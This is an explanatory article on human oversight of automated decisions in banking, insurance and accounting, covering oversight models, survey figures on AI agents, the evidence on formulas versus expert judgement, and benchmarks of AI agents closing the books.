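# Human control over automated decisions in accounting, banking and investment

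## What counts as human control of an automated financial decision?

Banks, insurers, accounting firms and investment managers use software to make or prepare a large share of their everyday decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, which account an invoice belongs to, whether to allow a card payment, and when a fund should sell a share. An automated decision is one that affects a customer, a ledger or a market and that software makes, or in practice settles, without a person weighing the case. Human control means that people can still change the outcome by setting limits beforehand, approving or refusing a case at the time, or correcting a wrong result afterwards.

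*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that rule-based systems and narrow statistical models have long supported credit scoring, underwriting and fraud detection. Newer software takes the next step itself, for instance by updating a customer's record or starting a payment. A large bank cannot have a person check every card payment, but its regulators expect somebody to be in charge. The debate is therefore mostly about which decisions need a person, at what point in the process, and with how much power to change the result.

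### One loan application, step by step

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks her bank for £20,000 to replace an oven. Software first gathers her credit file, two years of transactions on the business account, and the figures in the accounts she uploaded. A model uses this data to produce a score, which estimates the chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's lending rules turn the score into a recommendation. If the score is 7% and the bank's limit for this kind of loan is 6%, the recommendation is to decline. The decision comes next. She can appeal if the loan is declined, and if it is approved, the system executes the decision by drawing up the agreement and paying out the money.

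A person can be involved at any of these steps, with a different job at each. A clerk who checks the data may notice that the software has counted a one-off insurance payout as regular income. An analyst would not redo the scoring by hand but can test the model and remove a variable that distorts its scores. A loan officer who receives the recommendation can add soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, such as how candidly the baker explains a bad year. The officer can then accept the recommendation or override it by making a different decision. A second employee can hold the payment before it is sent. On appeal, a reviewer can reopen the whole file.

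The people in these positions have very different amounts of control. The appeals reviewer sees only refused applicants who complain, and so will not see a loan that the bank should never have granted. The clerk can correct the income figure but cannot change the 6% limit. Whoever set that limit has probably had more influence on the baker's application than anyone who opens her file.

The real decision is also sometimes made at a different step from the one labeled as the decision. If a loan officer gets forty files an hour and the screen shows only the word "decline", the software has in practice made the decision, even if the bank's process chart includes human approval. Asking what the human could have changed, and on what information, is a more useful test than asking whether a human took part.

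### What kind of software is doing the work

Fixed rules are instructions that people write out in full, such as "refuse any applicant under 18". The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can trace why.

Statistical models, including most of what banks call machine learning, find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. The baker's 7% would come from such a model. The same inputs usually produce the same output, but the reasons for that output can be hard to state.

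A language model produces text after training on a vast amount of writing, so it could summarise the baker's accounts or draft her refusal letter. Mills warns that such models can answer similar questions differently, and that an answer may be plausible but wrong.

An AI agent plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal someone has set. It might request a missing tax return, run a score, fill in an agreement and send it for signature.

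One lending process can contain all four types, and the type affects how control works. People control a fixed rule by rewriting it. Nobody knows an agent's exact steps in advance, so control depends much more on which tools and accounts it can reach. Agents are also hard to count because, as Mills observes, vendors now sell some older rule-based workflows as "agentic" although they involve little real autonomy.

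### The forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) gives a fairly complete set of the usual terms for human control. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its paper offers firms non-binding practices to choose from. It lists six common forms of human oversight.

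Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board gives approving a health insurance claim as an example and suggests this form of control when accuracy matters more than speed. This advice depends on the empirical claim that a person's approval makes the decision more accurate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, counts against that claim.

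Human-on-the-loop means the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. The person has control only if the action is slow enough to interrupt or can be undone. A bank's chatbot, for example, might handle routine questions alone and alert a member of staff when a customer sounds frustrated or the system's confidence in its answer is low. This works well enough for a chat but much less well for an instant payment, because the money may be gone before the person reacts.

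With human-in-command, people set the purpose, limits and degree of autonomy but do not review individual decisions. A lender's executives might allow an agent to chase applicants for missing documents but bar it from quoting an interest rate. The Financial Stability Board associates this approach with highly autonomous systems, and some firms expect to move towards it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers, meeting in late 2025, said agents make the human-in-the-loop approach harder to apply. Several wanted risk management to place more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes a whole system may produce.

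A kill switch immediately halts or restricts an automated system. The standard case is a trading firm that shuts down an algorithm sending faulty orders. A bank can also design a system to fall back in stages, gradually handing over to staff.

Contestability is the affected person's ability to have a decision explained, reviewed and corrected. Examples include the baker's appeal and the Financial Stability Board's case of a customer who suspects that a loan was refused because of bias.

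In the remaining item on the list, AI-in-the-loop, AI helps the overseers. A second AI system monitors the first one's performance, and staff respond to its alerts. The Financial Stability Board thinks firms may need this as the number of systems outgrows the number of people who could watch them. However, staff then see only what the monitoring software flags.

A firm can combine these controls. A kill switch and a right of appeal can be added to any of the others, and a lender may well have staff approve each large loan but check only a sample of the small ones.

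Long before AI, bankers and accountants used a control called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, under which whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. For example, one clerk enters a £40,000 payment to a supplier, and a colleague with a separate login releases it. Fraud then takes two people, and the colleague may catch the clerk's mistakes. The rule concerns whether the two parties are independent, not whether either is human. If software prepares the payment and a person releases it, the process is both maker-checker and human-in-the-loop. If one program prepares it and another releases it, the process still nominally follows maker-checker, but the second check adds very little if the programs share a supplier, a data feed or a flaw.

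### A scale of autonomy

Mills asks what is left for the person to do as the AI does more. The review adapts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the human's role.

| Level | The person is | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request with a task the person runs | Summarises the terms of a product |
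| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings accounts while the customer refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks the person for guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Acts, with the person's sign-off at key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the person monitors | Carries out approved actions and keeps a log for review |

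Mills describes level 3 in two different ways. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation while the human decides. In the diagram that sets out the scale, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The baker's loan officer still makes the decision under the first wording, but under the second only advises a process that carries on regardless. Because the boundary of an automated decision lies somewhere around this level, a firm that reports being "at level 3" reveals little about whether a human makes its decisions.

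The levels of the scale also do not correspond exactly to the forms of oversight. An approver signs off on key steps, whereas human-in-the-loop oversight, as the Financial Stability Board defines it, covers every decision. An observer could be someone watching a screen all day (on the loop) or a committee that reviews outcomes once a quarter (closer to in command). In most of the examples, the person is a customer with an AI assistant, so the human in control may not work for the bank.

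The scale is useful for showing how the risks change. At the low levels, the concern is whether the AI is accurate and whether people rely on it too much. At higher levels, according to Mills, the harder questions are about consent, accountability and redress, because nobody makes the individual decision any more. The review expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous (level 5).

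### Control and accountability can come apart

Control means being able to change the outcome of a decision, and accountability means having to answer for that outcome. In a small bank fifty years ago, the same manager usually had both, but automation makes it easy to separate them.

The loan officer who handles forty files an hour is accountable but has little control, because the officer signs the refusal without the time or information to reach another result. A software supplier may have control without much accountability. If an update to its model shifts every score by a percentage point, the supplier has changed the outcome for thousands of applicants who have no contract with it.

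The Financial Stability Board holds that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA and three other UK regulators took a similar position in October 2026 on personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. The regulators stated that an agent's autonomy does not lessen the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. But accountability does not guarantee control, because a bank can be fully accountable for a system that none of its staff could have corrected in time.

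### How much firms automate now

The main UK count comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. It is the fourth in their joint series of surveys. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, of which 105 covered the full questionnaire, including the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Of the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

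Most of those agents have little freedom. Among the full responses, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that can execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. DIGIT also reports that no more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

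The 46% figure probably matters more than the 2% figure, which has attracted the attention. An agent that executes actions under preset rules presumably does so without human approval each time, which is human-in-command on a small scale. Both figures are shares of firms, and a firm can fall into several groups. They don't measure how many decisions the agents handle.

Agents are only a small part of automated decision-making in finance. A model that blocks a card payment or scores a loan need not be an agent, and a fixed rule may not count as AI at all. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are the leading uses of AI in risk and compliance worldwide. The latest figure on automated decisions across all kinds of AI comes from the UK regulators' 2024 survey. Financial Reporter's *75% of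 financial services firms using AI* reported that 55% of AI use cases in that survey involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, which Tech Monitor explained as having human oversight for critical decisions. The survey predates the spread of agents, so it is at best a historical baseline.

A firm's control over automated decisions depends partly on who supplies the AI. In 2026, third parties provided 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those with high materiality, meaning those where an error could do the most harm. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that the second figure was 35% in 2024. Firms put only about 7% of their systems in that class. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built themselves, only 24% did so for the AI they had bought, and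 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A bank in that position can refuse or switch off a supplier's model, but it may be unable to work out why the model got a decision wrong or fix it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that human approval and review before deployment were widespread, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common.

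Firms reported all of this about themselves, and the survey was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* when it opened. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the questions changed between editions, so the rise from 75% to 86% is a loose comparison, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. According to Lewis Silkin, ten firms held 43% of all the reported systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. Firms also have some reason to choose the more cautious answer when describing their agents to their own regulator.

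Other counts differ widely. Some 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong had adopted agentic AI, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, a news report on research from January to July 2026. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found agents at 62% of financial firms, and CIO Dive reports that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Differences in practice alone seem unlikely to explain this spread. An agent that pays small invoices under a fixed limit could easily count as autonomous for the Alliance and as rule-bound for the Bank of England.

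## Why automate such decisions, and why hold back?

A firm that lets an agent pay small invoices expects that a clerk's time would cost more than the mistakes the clerk would catch. Whether the firm is right depends partly on how well people judge such cases. Psychologists were measuring this long before banks had AI agents, and the oldest argument for automation comes from their results.

### Formulas and experts

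In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained professionals with simple formulas at predicting the same thing, such as how well a student would do. The professionals used the clinical method, in which a person looks over the facts and forms an opinion, while the formulas represented the statistical or mechanical method, in which an equation turns the facts into a prediction. A loan officer who reads a file and makes up her mind is using the clinical method.

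The equation is usually a linear model, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

For a business loan, x₁ might be the firm's debts as a share of its assets and x₂ its years of trading. Statisticians normally choose the weights that fit past cases best. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even crude weights are good enough. One test concerned psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers later rated them. The admissions committee's opinion of the applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted weights for exam scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. The same formula with equal weights reached 0.48. However, the committee's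 figure is based on only 23 students, and even the equal-weight formula left about three quarters of the variation in ratings unexplained.

Dawes's explanation is that experts know which facts matter but are bad at combining facts of different kinds. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. An experienced lender is therefore still the right person to judge whether a bakery's seasonal dip in sales matters, and software can combine that judgment with the other facts.

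In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In roughly half, the choice of method made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

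Defenders of expert judgement can reply that these comparisons leave out the expert's main advantage. Dawes knew of no study in which experts beat a formula when both had the same facts in a form the formula could use. A loan officer may have soft information that never reaches the file, and an equation cannot use it unless somebody scores it. But extra information can mislead. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the material included interviews, and that experience did not change the general result. Studies of patients and students cannot settle what a loan officer adds, but there is separate evidence from lending.

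### When two people judge the same file

A formula gives identical cases the same answer, while people often judge them differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" and describe an insurance company that had its underwriters, the staff who set premiums, price identical cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%, but the median difference was 55%. This means that if one underwriter asked for $9,500, a colleague might well ask for $16,700. Such errors don't cancel out for the company, because it loses the customers it overcharges and loses money on the ones it undercharges.

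Dawes reports a way to see how noise makes expert judgement less accurate. A researcher builds a linear model that predicts an expert's own judgements, then uses the model in the expert's place. Although the model is based entirely on the expert's judgements, it usually predicts the real outcome better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's policy without the irrelevant influences that affect the expert from day to day.

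The one published exception that Dawes knew of comes from banking. In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers 72%. Lewis Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very skewed distributions, and 72% of the models did better than their officers. Because the result depended on how the data were prepared, it is weak evidence for either side. The officers also saw only the ratios and never met a manager.

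Consistency is of little use if the rule is wrong. Scoring formulas always give the same result for the same inputs, but language models may not, so a bank that replaces its underwriters with a language model may bring back some of the inconsistency. The bank can at least measure this inconsistency by running the same file through the model a hundred times, which would not work with an underwriter who remembers the file.

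### What automation saves and what waiting costs

Automation can save a lot of time. The Financial Stability Board describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Each assessment used to take a day, or two to three days if it was complex. Software now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft.

Banks hope to turn such gains into lower staff costs. In May 2026, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, HSBC was looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would help shrink its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objected that productivity statistics did not yet show a boom large enough for companies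 to replace people on this scale. The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, wanted people to check results at many points in a chain of AI processes. Every such check reduces the savings, so oversight weakens the financial case for automation.

Software also leaves more for an auditor to examine. She can rerun last year's 10,000 loan applications, changing only the postcode, and count how many decisions change. A loan officer who has to explain a refusal from last March may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with it. This advantage shrinks when the bank has bought the model. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, notes that most of the large language models financial institutions use come from a few suppliers that do not share their training data or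 testing methods (GFMA, 2026).

Keeping the old process also has drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives the example that a bank without AI may be less able to monitor fraud. GFMA welcomed this as a more balanced view, and Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, agreed in its *Response to Consultation*. The two groups are rarely on the same side. The final version of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), mentions reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats.

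A case in the Board's draft gives a rough idea of the size of this cost. A large bank built an agent that watches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The agent contributed to the fall, but a before-and-after comparison at one bank cannot show by how much. Because the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, the case is a good argument for using AI but not for removing human approval.

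GFMA makes a separate argument for removing the person, and only for some uses. It asked the Board to avoid wording that would require human oversight in all circumstances. For lower-risk and internal tasks, it prefers automated alerts and independent testing to manual steps that add no value. It also thinks firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step exists on paper. GFMA represents firms that would save money this way, but the principle of judging oversight by whether it works is sound, and it also counts against firms that keep a reviewer mainly for show.

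### Objections that weaken as software improves

Meehl himself gave the classic argument against trusting a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. Financial decisions can also depend on facts that a model leaves out. The baker's sales may have halved for four months because the council dug up her street, but a model with no field for roadworks will classify her business as failing.

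*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) uses the example of company managers to explain the value of discretion. An owner could order a manager to buy materials at a fixed price, but would then miss out if the market price fell. Even with an order to buy at the lowest price, the manager could not act on rumours that a supplier is in trouble. Discretion lets the manager respond to things nobody thought to write down. It loses value once the decision becomes computable, which Fagan expects to happen in more and more areas. But some changes are unforeseeable, and Fagan gives this as the reason no corporation has yet done away with managerial discretion.

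People who are allowed to override a formula for "broken legs", decisive facts that the formula leaves out, see too many of them. A loan officer who can make exceptions can find something special about nearly every likeable applicant, and each unjustified exception loses some of the formula's accuracy. Exceptions improve on the formula only if the officer reserves them for rare and plainly decisive facts.

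The strength of this objection as a case for a human decision-maker depends on what information the software can take in. A language model can read the baker's letter about the roadworks, which a scoring model with twenty variables cannot, and could also ask her for the council's notice. As software handles more kinds of information, fewer cases need a person simply because they are unusual.

A change in the whole economy is harder to deal with. The Financial Stability Board warns that models trained on historical data may do badly in new market conditions. The same is true of people, since a loan officer who has worked only in good years has no experience of a crisis. Better software may adapt faster, but there is a limit to what any system can learn from events that have not happened yet. Having a person approve each loan would not help much, because every officer would be applying the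 same outdated experience. It would be more useful to have someone watch for repayments departing from the forecast, with the authority to tighten the limits or stop the model.

The worry that agents will misunderstand their instructions also depends on the current state of the technology. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board's final guidance drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase GFMA had opposed. The guidance now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, and it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. If agents became reliably better than staff at understanding what an instruction was meant to achieve, this reason for supervising them would weaken.

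### Objections that better software does not remove

A loan officer with a mistaken belief about bakeries harms the bakers who apply at one branch, but a model with the same error harms bakers who apply at any of the lender's branches, or to any other lender that has bought the model.

When lenders all use the same model with the same limit, an applicant wrongly refused by one has no second chance with the others. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good applicant is wrongly refused by all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they share one model and limit, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender is as accurate as before, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would find nothing new.

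In markets, an error shared by many funds' models spreads through prices. If the models respond to the same sell signal, the funds sell together, which lowers the price and triggers more selling. The Financial Stability Board warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure can lead to such herding. GFMA lists correlated model failures during a period of stress among the risks that authorities should examine.

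People herd too. Loan officers take similar courses, look at the same credit files and follow the same fashions, so five human lenders were never really independent. And once someone finds a fault in a shared model, the supplier can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a fault shared by several thousand loan officers. The dispute is therefore about how much more alike software makes firms. The Board and GFMA both describe this possible danger, but neither estimates its size.

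More accurate models would make fewer errors, but they would also give every firm a reason to buy from the best supplier, and the remaining errors would then coincide. GFMA wants authorities to treat dependence on a few suppliers as a risk to the whole system rather than leave each firm to manage it. That would suit its members, but it is also a reasonable request, because a bank cannot see which models its competitors run. Adding human reviewers restores some independence only if they form their own view of the case. Five people approving the same recommendation from the same model would leave the odds close to 1 in 10.

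People also learn to game fixed rules. If a lender refuses any firm whose balance is under £2,000 at the end of the month, brokers will soon tell clients to borrow from a relative on the 30th. The balance then stops predicting repayment, even though it predicted it well in the historical data. Criminals do this more systematically. The Financial Stability Board describes attackers who make small, hard-to-detect changes to a model's input so that it gives the wrong answer, or who plant false examples in its training data.

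Cheats can fool human judges too, with charm and forged documents. A bank can make an automated system harder to cheat by changing a rule overnight, keeping it secret, or picking some cases at random for closer checking. Better models make crude tricks harder, but cheats can use better models too. A person who is free to flag anything that looks odd is useful mainly because a cheat cannot test tricks on that person thousands of times.

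The objection that automation erodes skill gets stronger as software improves, because people step in less often and have less practice when they are needed. A junior analyst learns what a bad loan looks like by working through hundreds of ordinary ones. If software handles the ordinary ones, the analyst sees only a few hard cases a month and has nothing to compare them to. A bank that cuts its back office also loses the people it would have recruited as supervisors.

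Some of that loss is harmless. Banks manage well without clerks who can work out compound interest by hand. The loss matters where the plan for a failure assumes that staff will take over, for example after someone has used a kill switch. A bank with such a plan can maintain the skill by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. This costs money, but it also shows how often their decisions differ from the software's.

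### Choosing, and being heard

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, objected to automating important decisions for reasons other than the quality of the results. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his central distinction was between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can in principle hand to a machine, while choosing comes from judgement, which takes in things outside mathematics, such as emotions. He concluded that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

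Part of this case was a forecast about technology that now looks wrong. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that Weizenbaum thought a general solution to machine understanding of language impossible, because everyday talk depends heavily on context. Language models now hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject. But the moral part of the case did not depend on that forecast. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, stresses that Weizenbaum attacked certain uses of AI, not its possibility. It retells a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative, treating a question about what ought to be done as a question about means.

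The baker's loan shows how the distinction might apply in a bank. Suppose the bank earns £600 on a loan of this kind if the borrower repays and loses £9,400 on average if she does not. It breaks even when the chance of default, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 600 = p × 9,400

which gives p = 6%, the limit that turned her down. This is deciding in Weizenbaum's sense, because the limit follows from the figures. But the sum counts only the bank's money. It gives no weight to what a refusal does to her livelihood, or to what an unaffordable loan would do to it. More data can tell the bank how large those effects are, but not how much it should care about them. Someone has to choose that, and better software does not change the fact. The argument supports human control over aims and limits. It does not show that a person must apply the 6% to each applicant.

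One argument for human control is that a person whose livelihood depends on a decision should be able to put her case to somebody who can make an exception, even if the hearing makes the decision no more accurate. Without that power, an employee who listens kindly and then reads out the software's answer has not given her a hearing. Defenders of this view say that scoring groups a borrower with similar borrowers, but she has reasons of her own and is entitled to have somebody answer them. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that human dignity cannot be reduced to calculation, and that some high-stakes automation should be ruled out even where the person has nominally consented. It is a position paper about digital life in general, so it offers a principle but no test for distinguishing loan decisions from card payments.

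There are good objections to such a right. Exceptions tend to go to people who are articulate and confident, or who remind the reviewer of himself, which brings back the noise that the formula removed. Many customers would also prefer a quick answer to a sympathetic one, and hardly anyone wants a hearing about a £12 card payment. The claim is most persuasive where a mistake could cost someone a home or a business, and where the person affected knows something relevant that is missing from the file. An appeal after the decision may satisfy it, but only for people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do so.

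A machine could read the baker's letter, ask sensible questions and have the authority to go above the 6% limit. If she is due a proper answer to her reasons, a capable enough system could provide it, and this argument for a human would weaken along with the others that depend on capability. But she may be due the attention of somebody who understands what losing a business means and has to live with having refused her, and greater accuracy would not enable a machine to give her that. Anyone who insists on a human listener for that reason should also accept that some exceptions will turn out badly and that other borrowers will pay for them through higher interest rates.

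## What in bookkeeping, financial reporting and audit can be left to software?

Accounting is one of the easier parts of finance to automate, at least near the start of the accounting cycle, the series of steps that turns single transactions into published accounts. Bookkeeping decisions, such as whether to record diesel under transport or fuel, rarely affect anyone seriously enough to call for a hearing, and another record can usually confirm the right answer. The later steps involve opinions about the future, so a figure can be misleading even when the arithmetic is correct.

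### From the invoice to the reconciled ledger

At a mill that sells flour to bakeries, the bookkeeping cycle starts when a document arrives, such as a £1,200 invoice from the garage that maintains the mill's vans. Software captures the supplier's name, the date and the amount. It can check that the lines add up to the total, that the garage is on the mill's list of suppliers and that nobody has already entered the invoice. It cannot determine from the invoice alone whether the garage did the work.

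The next step is posting, which means recording the transaction in the ledger, the firm's full set of accounts. The software adds £1,200 to an expense account and £1,200 to what the mill owes its suppliers. Software can guarantee that the two sides are equal, as they must be, but they would also be equal in the wrong accounts. If the garage replaced the brakes, the £1,200 is an expense for this year. If it fitted a refrigeration unit that will last ten years, the mill should record an asset and spread the cost over those years. An invoice that reads "work on van" doesn't show which job the garage did.

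Language models have become fairly good at choosing the account for a transaction. In 2026 Digits, which sells AI bookkeeping software, tested its own product and leading general-purpose models on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Five of the general models beat the human baseline, which none had done before. Digits' product got 97.8% right, 17 percentage points more than the best general model, so the human baseline must have been below 81%. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the general models do seem to have improved. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes an earlier Digits test in which none of 19 models reached 70%. Even 97.8% accuracy leaves 44 wrong entries in 2,000, and in that percentage an error on a parking fee counts as much as an error on a lorry.

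Software can then match the invoice with the order and with a record that the work was done, and later match the payment with the invoice. It can do this for every item, where a clerk might only have time for the large ones. Somebody still has to decide how big a difference to accept and what to do about larger ones. A £1,200 invoice against a £1,150 order could be a mistake, a small fraud, or a price rise that the transport manager agreed by phone. If one agent both prepares and releases the payment, the firm has given up the maker-checker control.

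Reconciling means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the cash in the ledger and the cash on the bank statement, and explaining any difference. Two records can agree and still both be wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on month-end work at invented companies, includes an example from a law firm. The agent had to reconcile the firm's record of costs it had advanced to clients with the matching ledger account. Both stood at $0.00, so the agent reported that they agreed. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of in that account, and the zero balance should have prompted the agent to look for them.

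A firm can reasonably let software capture, post, match and reconcile routine items without a person approving each one. Most errors at this stage are small and reversible. Mismatches and large or unusual items should go to somebody who knows the business. That person should also look at a random sample of entries that passed every check, because the law firm's error would never have appeared on a list of exceptions.

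### Closing the month

At the end of each month, accountants close the books by completing the month's records and finalizing its figures. They have to add costs that no document has yet recorded. If a mill uses electricity in December and the bill comes in January, December's accounts need an estimate of the cost, called an accrual. *AccountAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI accounting assistant, notes that the close is still not fully automated, even though firms have long tried to connect transactions to their accounts automatically. Developers now build agents for it. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists 69 finance agents in its test catalogue, including ones that calculate accruals, clear open items and match invoices between companies in the same group.

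Closing the books differs from posting a single transaction because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If an agent records a £5,000 loan repayment as an expense in January, the loan balance is wrong in February, and so is any interest the agent calculates from it. In 2025 the research company Penrose tested this with AccountingBench, in which language models closed a year of books, month by month, for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant reports that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, so a one-month trial would have misled the company's owners. The models had put some transactions in the wrong category, recorded others before working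 out what the source data meant, and then failed to correct the resulting errors.

Those models are old, and *APEX-Accounting* tests newer ones. Forty-two accounting experts helped build the test, which has 160 tasks set at ten invented companies, with about 14 grading criteria per task. Benchek and colleagues ran nine models on every task eight times. The best, Claude-Fable-5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never completely solved by any model.

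The gap between the first figure and the other two is less strange than it looks. Suppose a model met each criterion 95% of the time and its errors fell at random. It would get a task with 14 criteria completely right with probability

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

so about half its work would contain an error somewhere. An accountant who receives that work doesn't know which half.

Scores rose within months. In late November 2026, *APEX Benchmarks*, the results page of Mercor, the company behind the test, showed Gemini 4 Argon leading with 71.5%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The test had only 100 tasks by then, so the rise from 56.4% is a rough measure of progress. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

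The test may make agents look worse than they would at an ordinary firm. It uses companies chosen because three earlier models had scored badly on them, with contradictions planted in the files. It also leaves out any task that requires a person in the loop, so an agent cannot ask questions as a junior accountant regularly would. But the test covers each company at only one month-end, so it cannot show whether the newer models would still accumulate errors over a year, as the models in AccountingBench did.

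The type of mistake matters more for human control than the score. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and found that most of the failures were in reasoning and none were in using the software tools. In one run, the agent treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The agent had found the right papers but misjudged who had the authority to decide. Accruals and supporting schedules were the hardest type of task, at 51.0% for Claude-Fable-5, although data entry was not much better at 58.6%.

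Price is a minor obstacle. With a limit of $50 per task, Claude-Fable-5 cost $32.36 on average, and Muse-Spark-1.1 came within four percentage points of its score for $5.25. The accountant who has to find the errors costs more. Until agents are much more consistent, a sensible division is for the agent to prepare the close and for an accountant to approve it, spending most of their time on accruals and on any entry that requires someone's permission.

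### What happens when accountants use it

The main field evidence comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Working with a company that sells AI accounting software, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms (MIT Sloan, *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*).

*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Closing the month took 7.5 days less, down from an average of 21.6 days to 14.1. Users' ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use.

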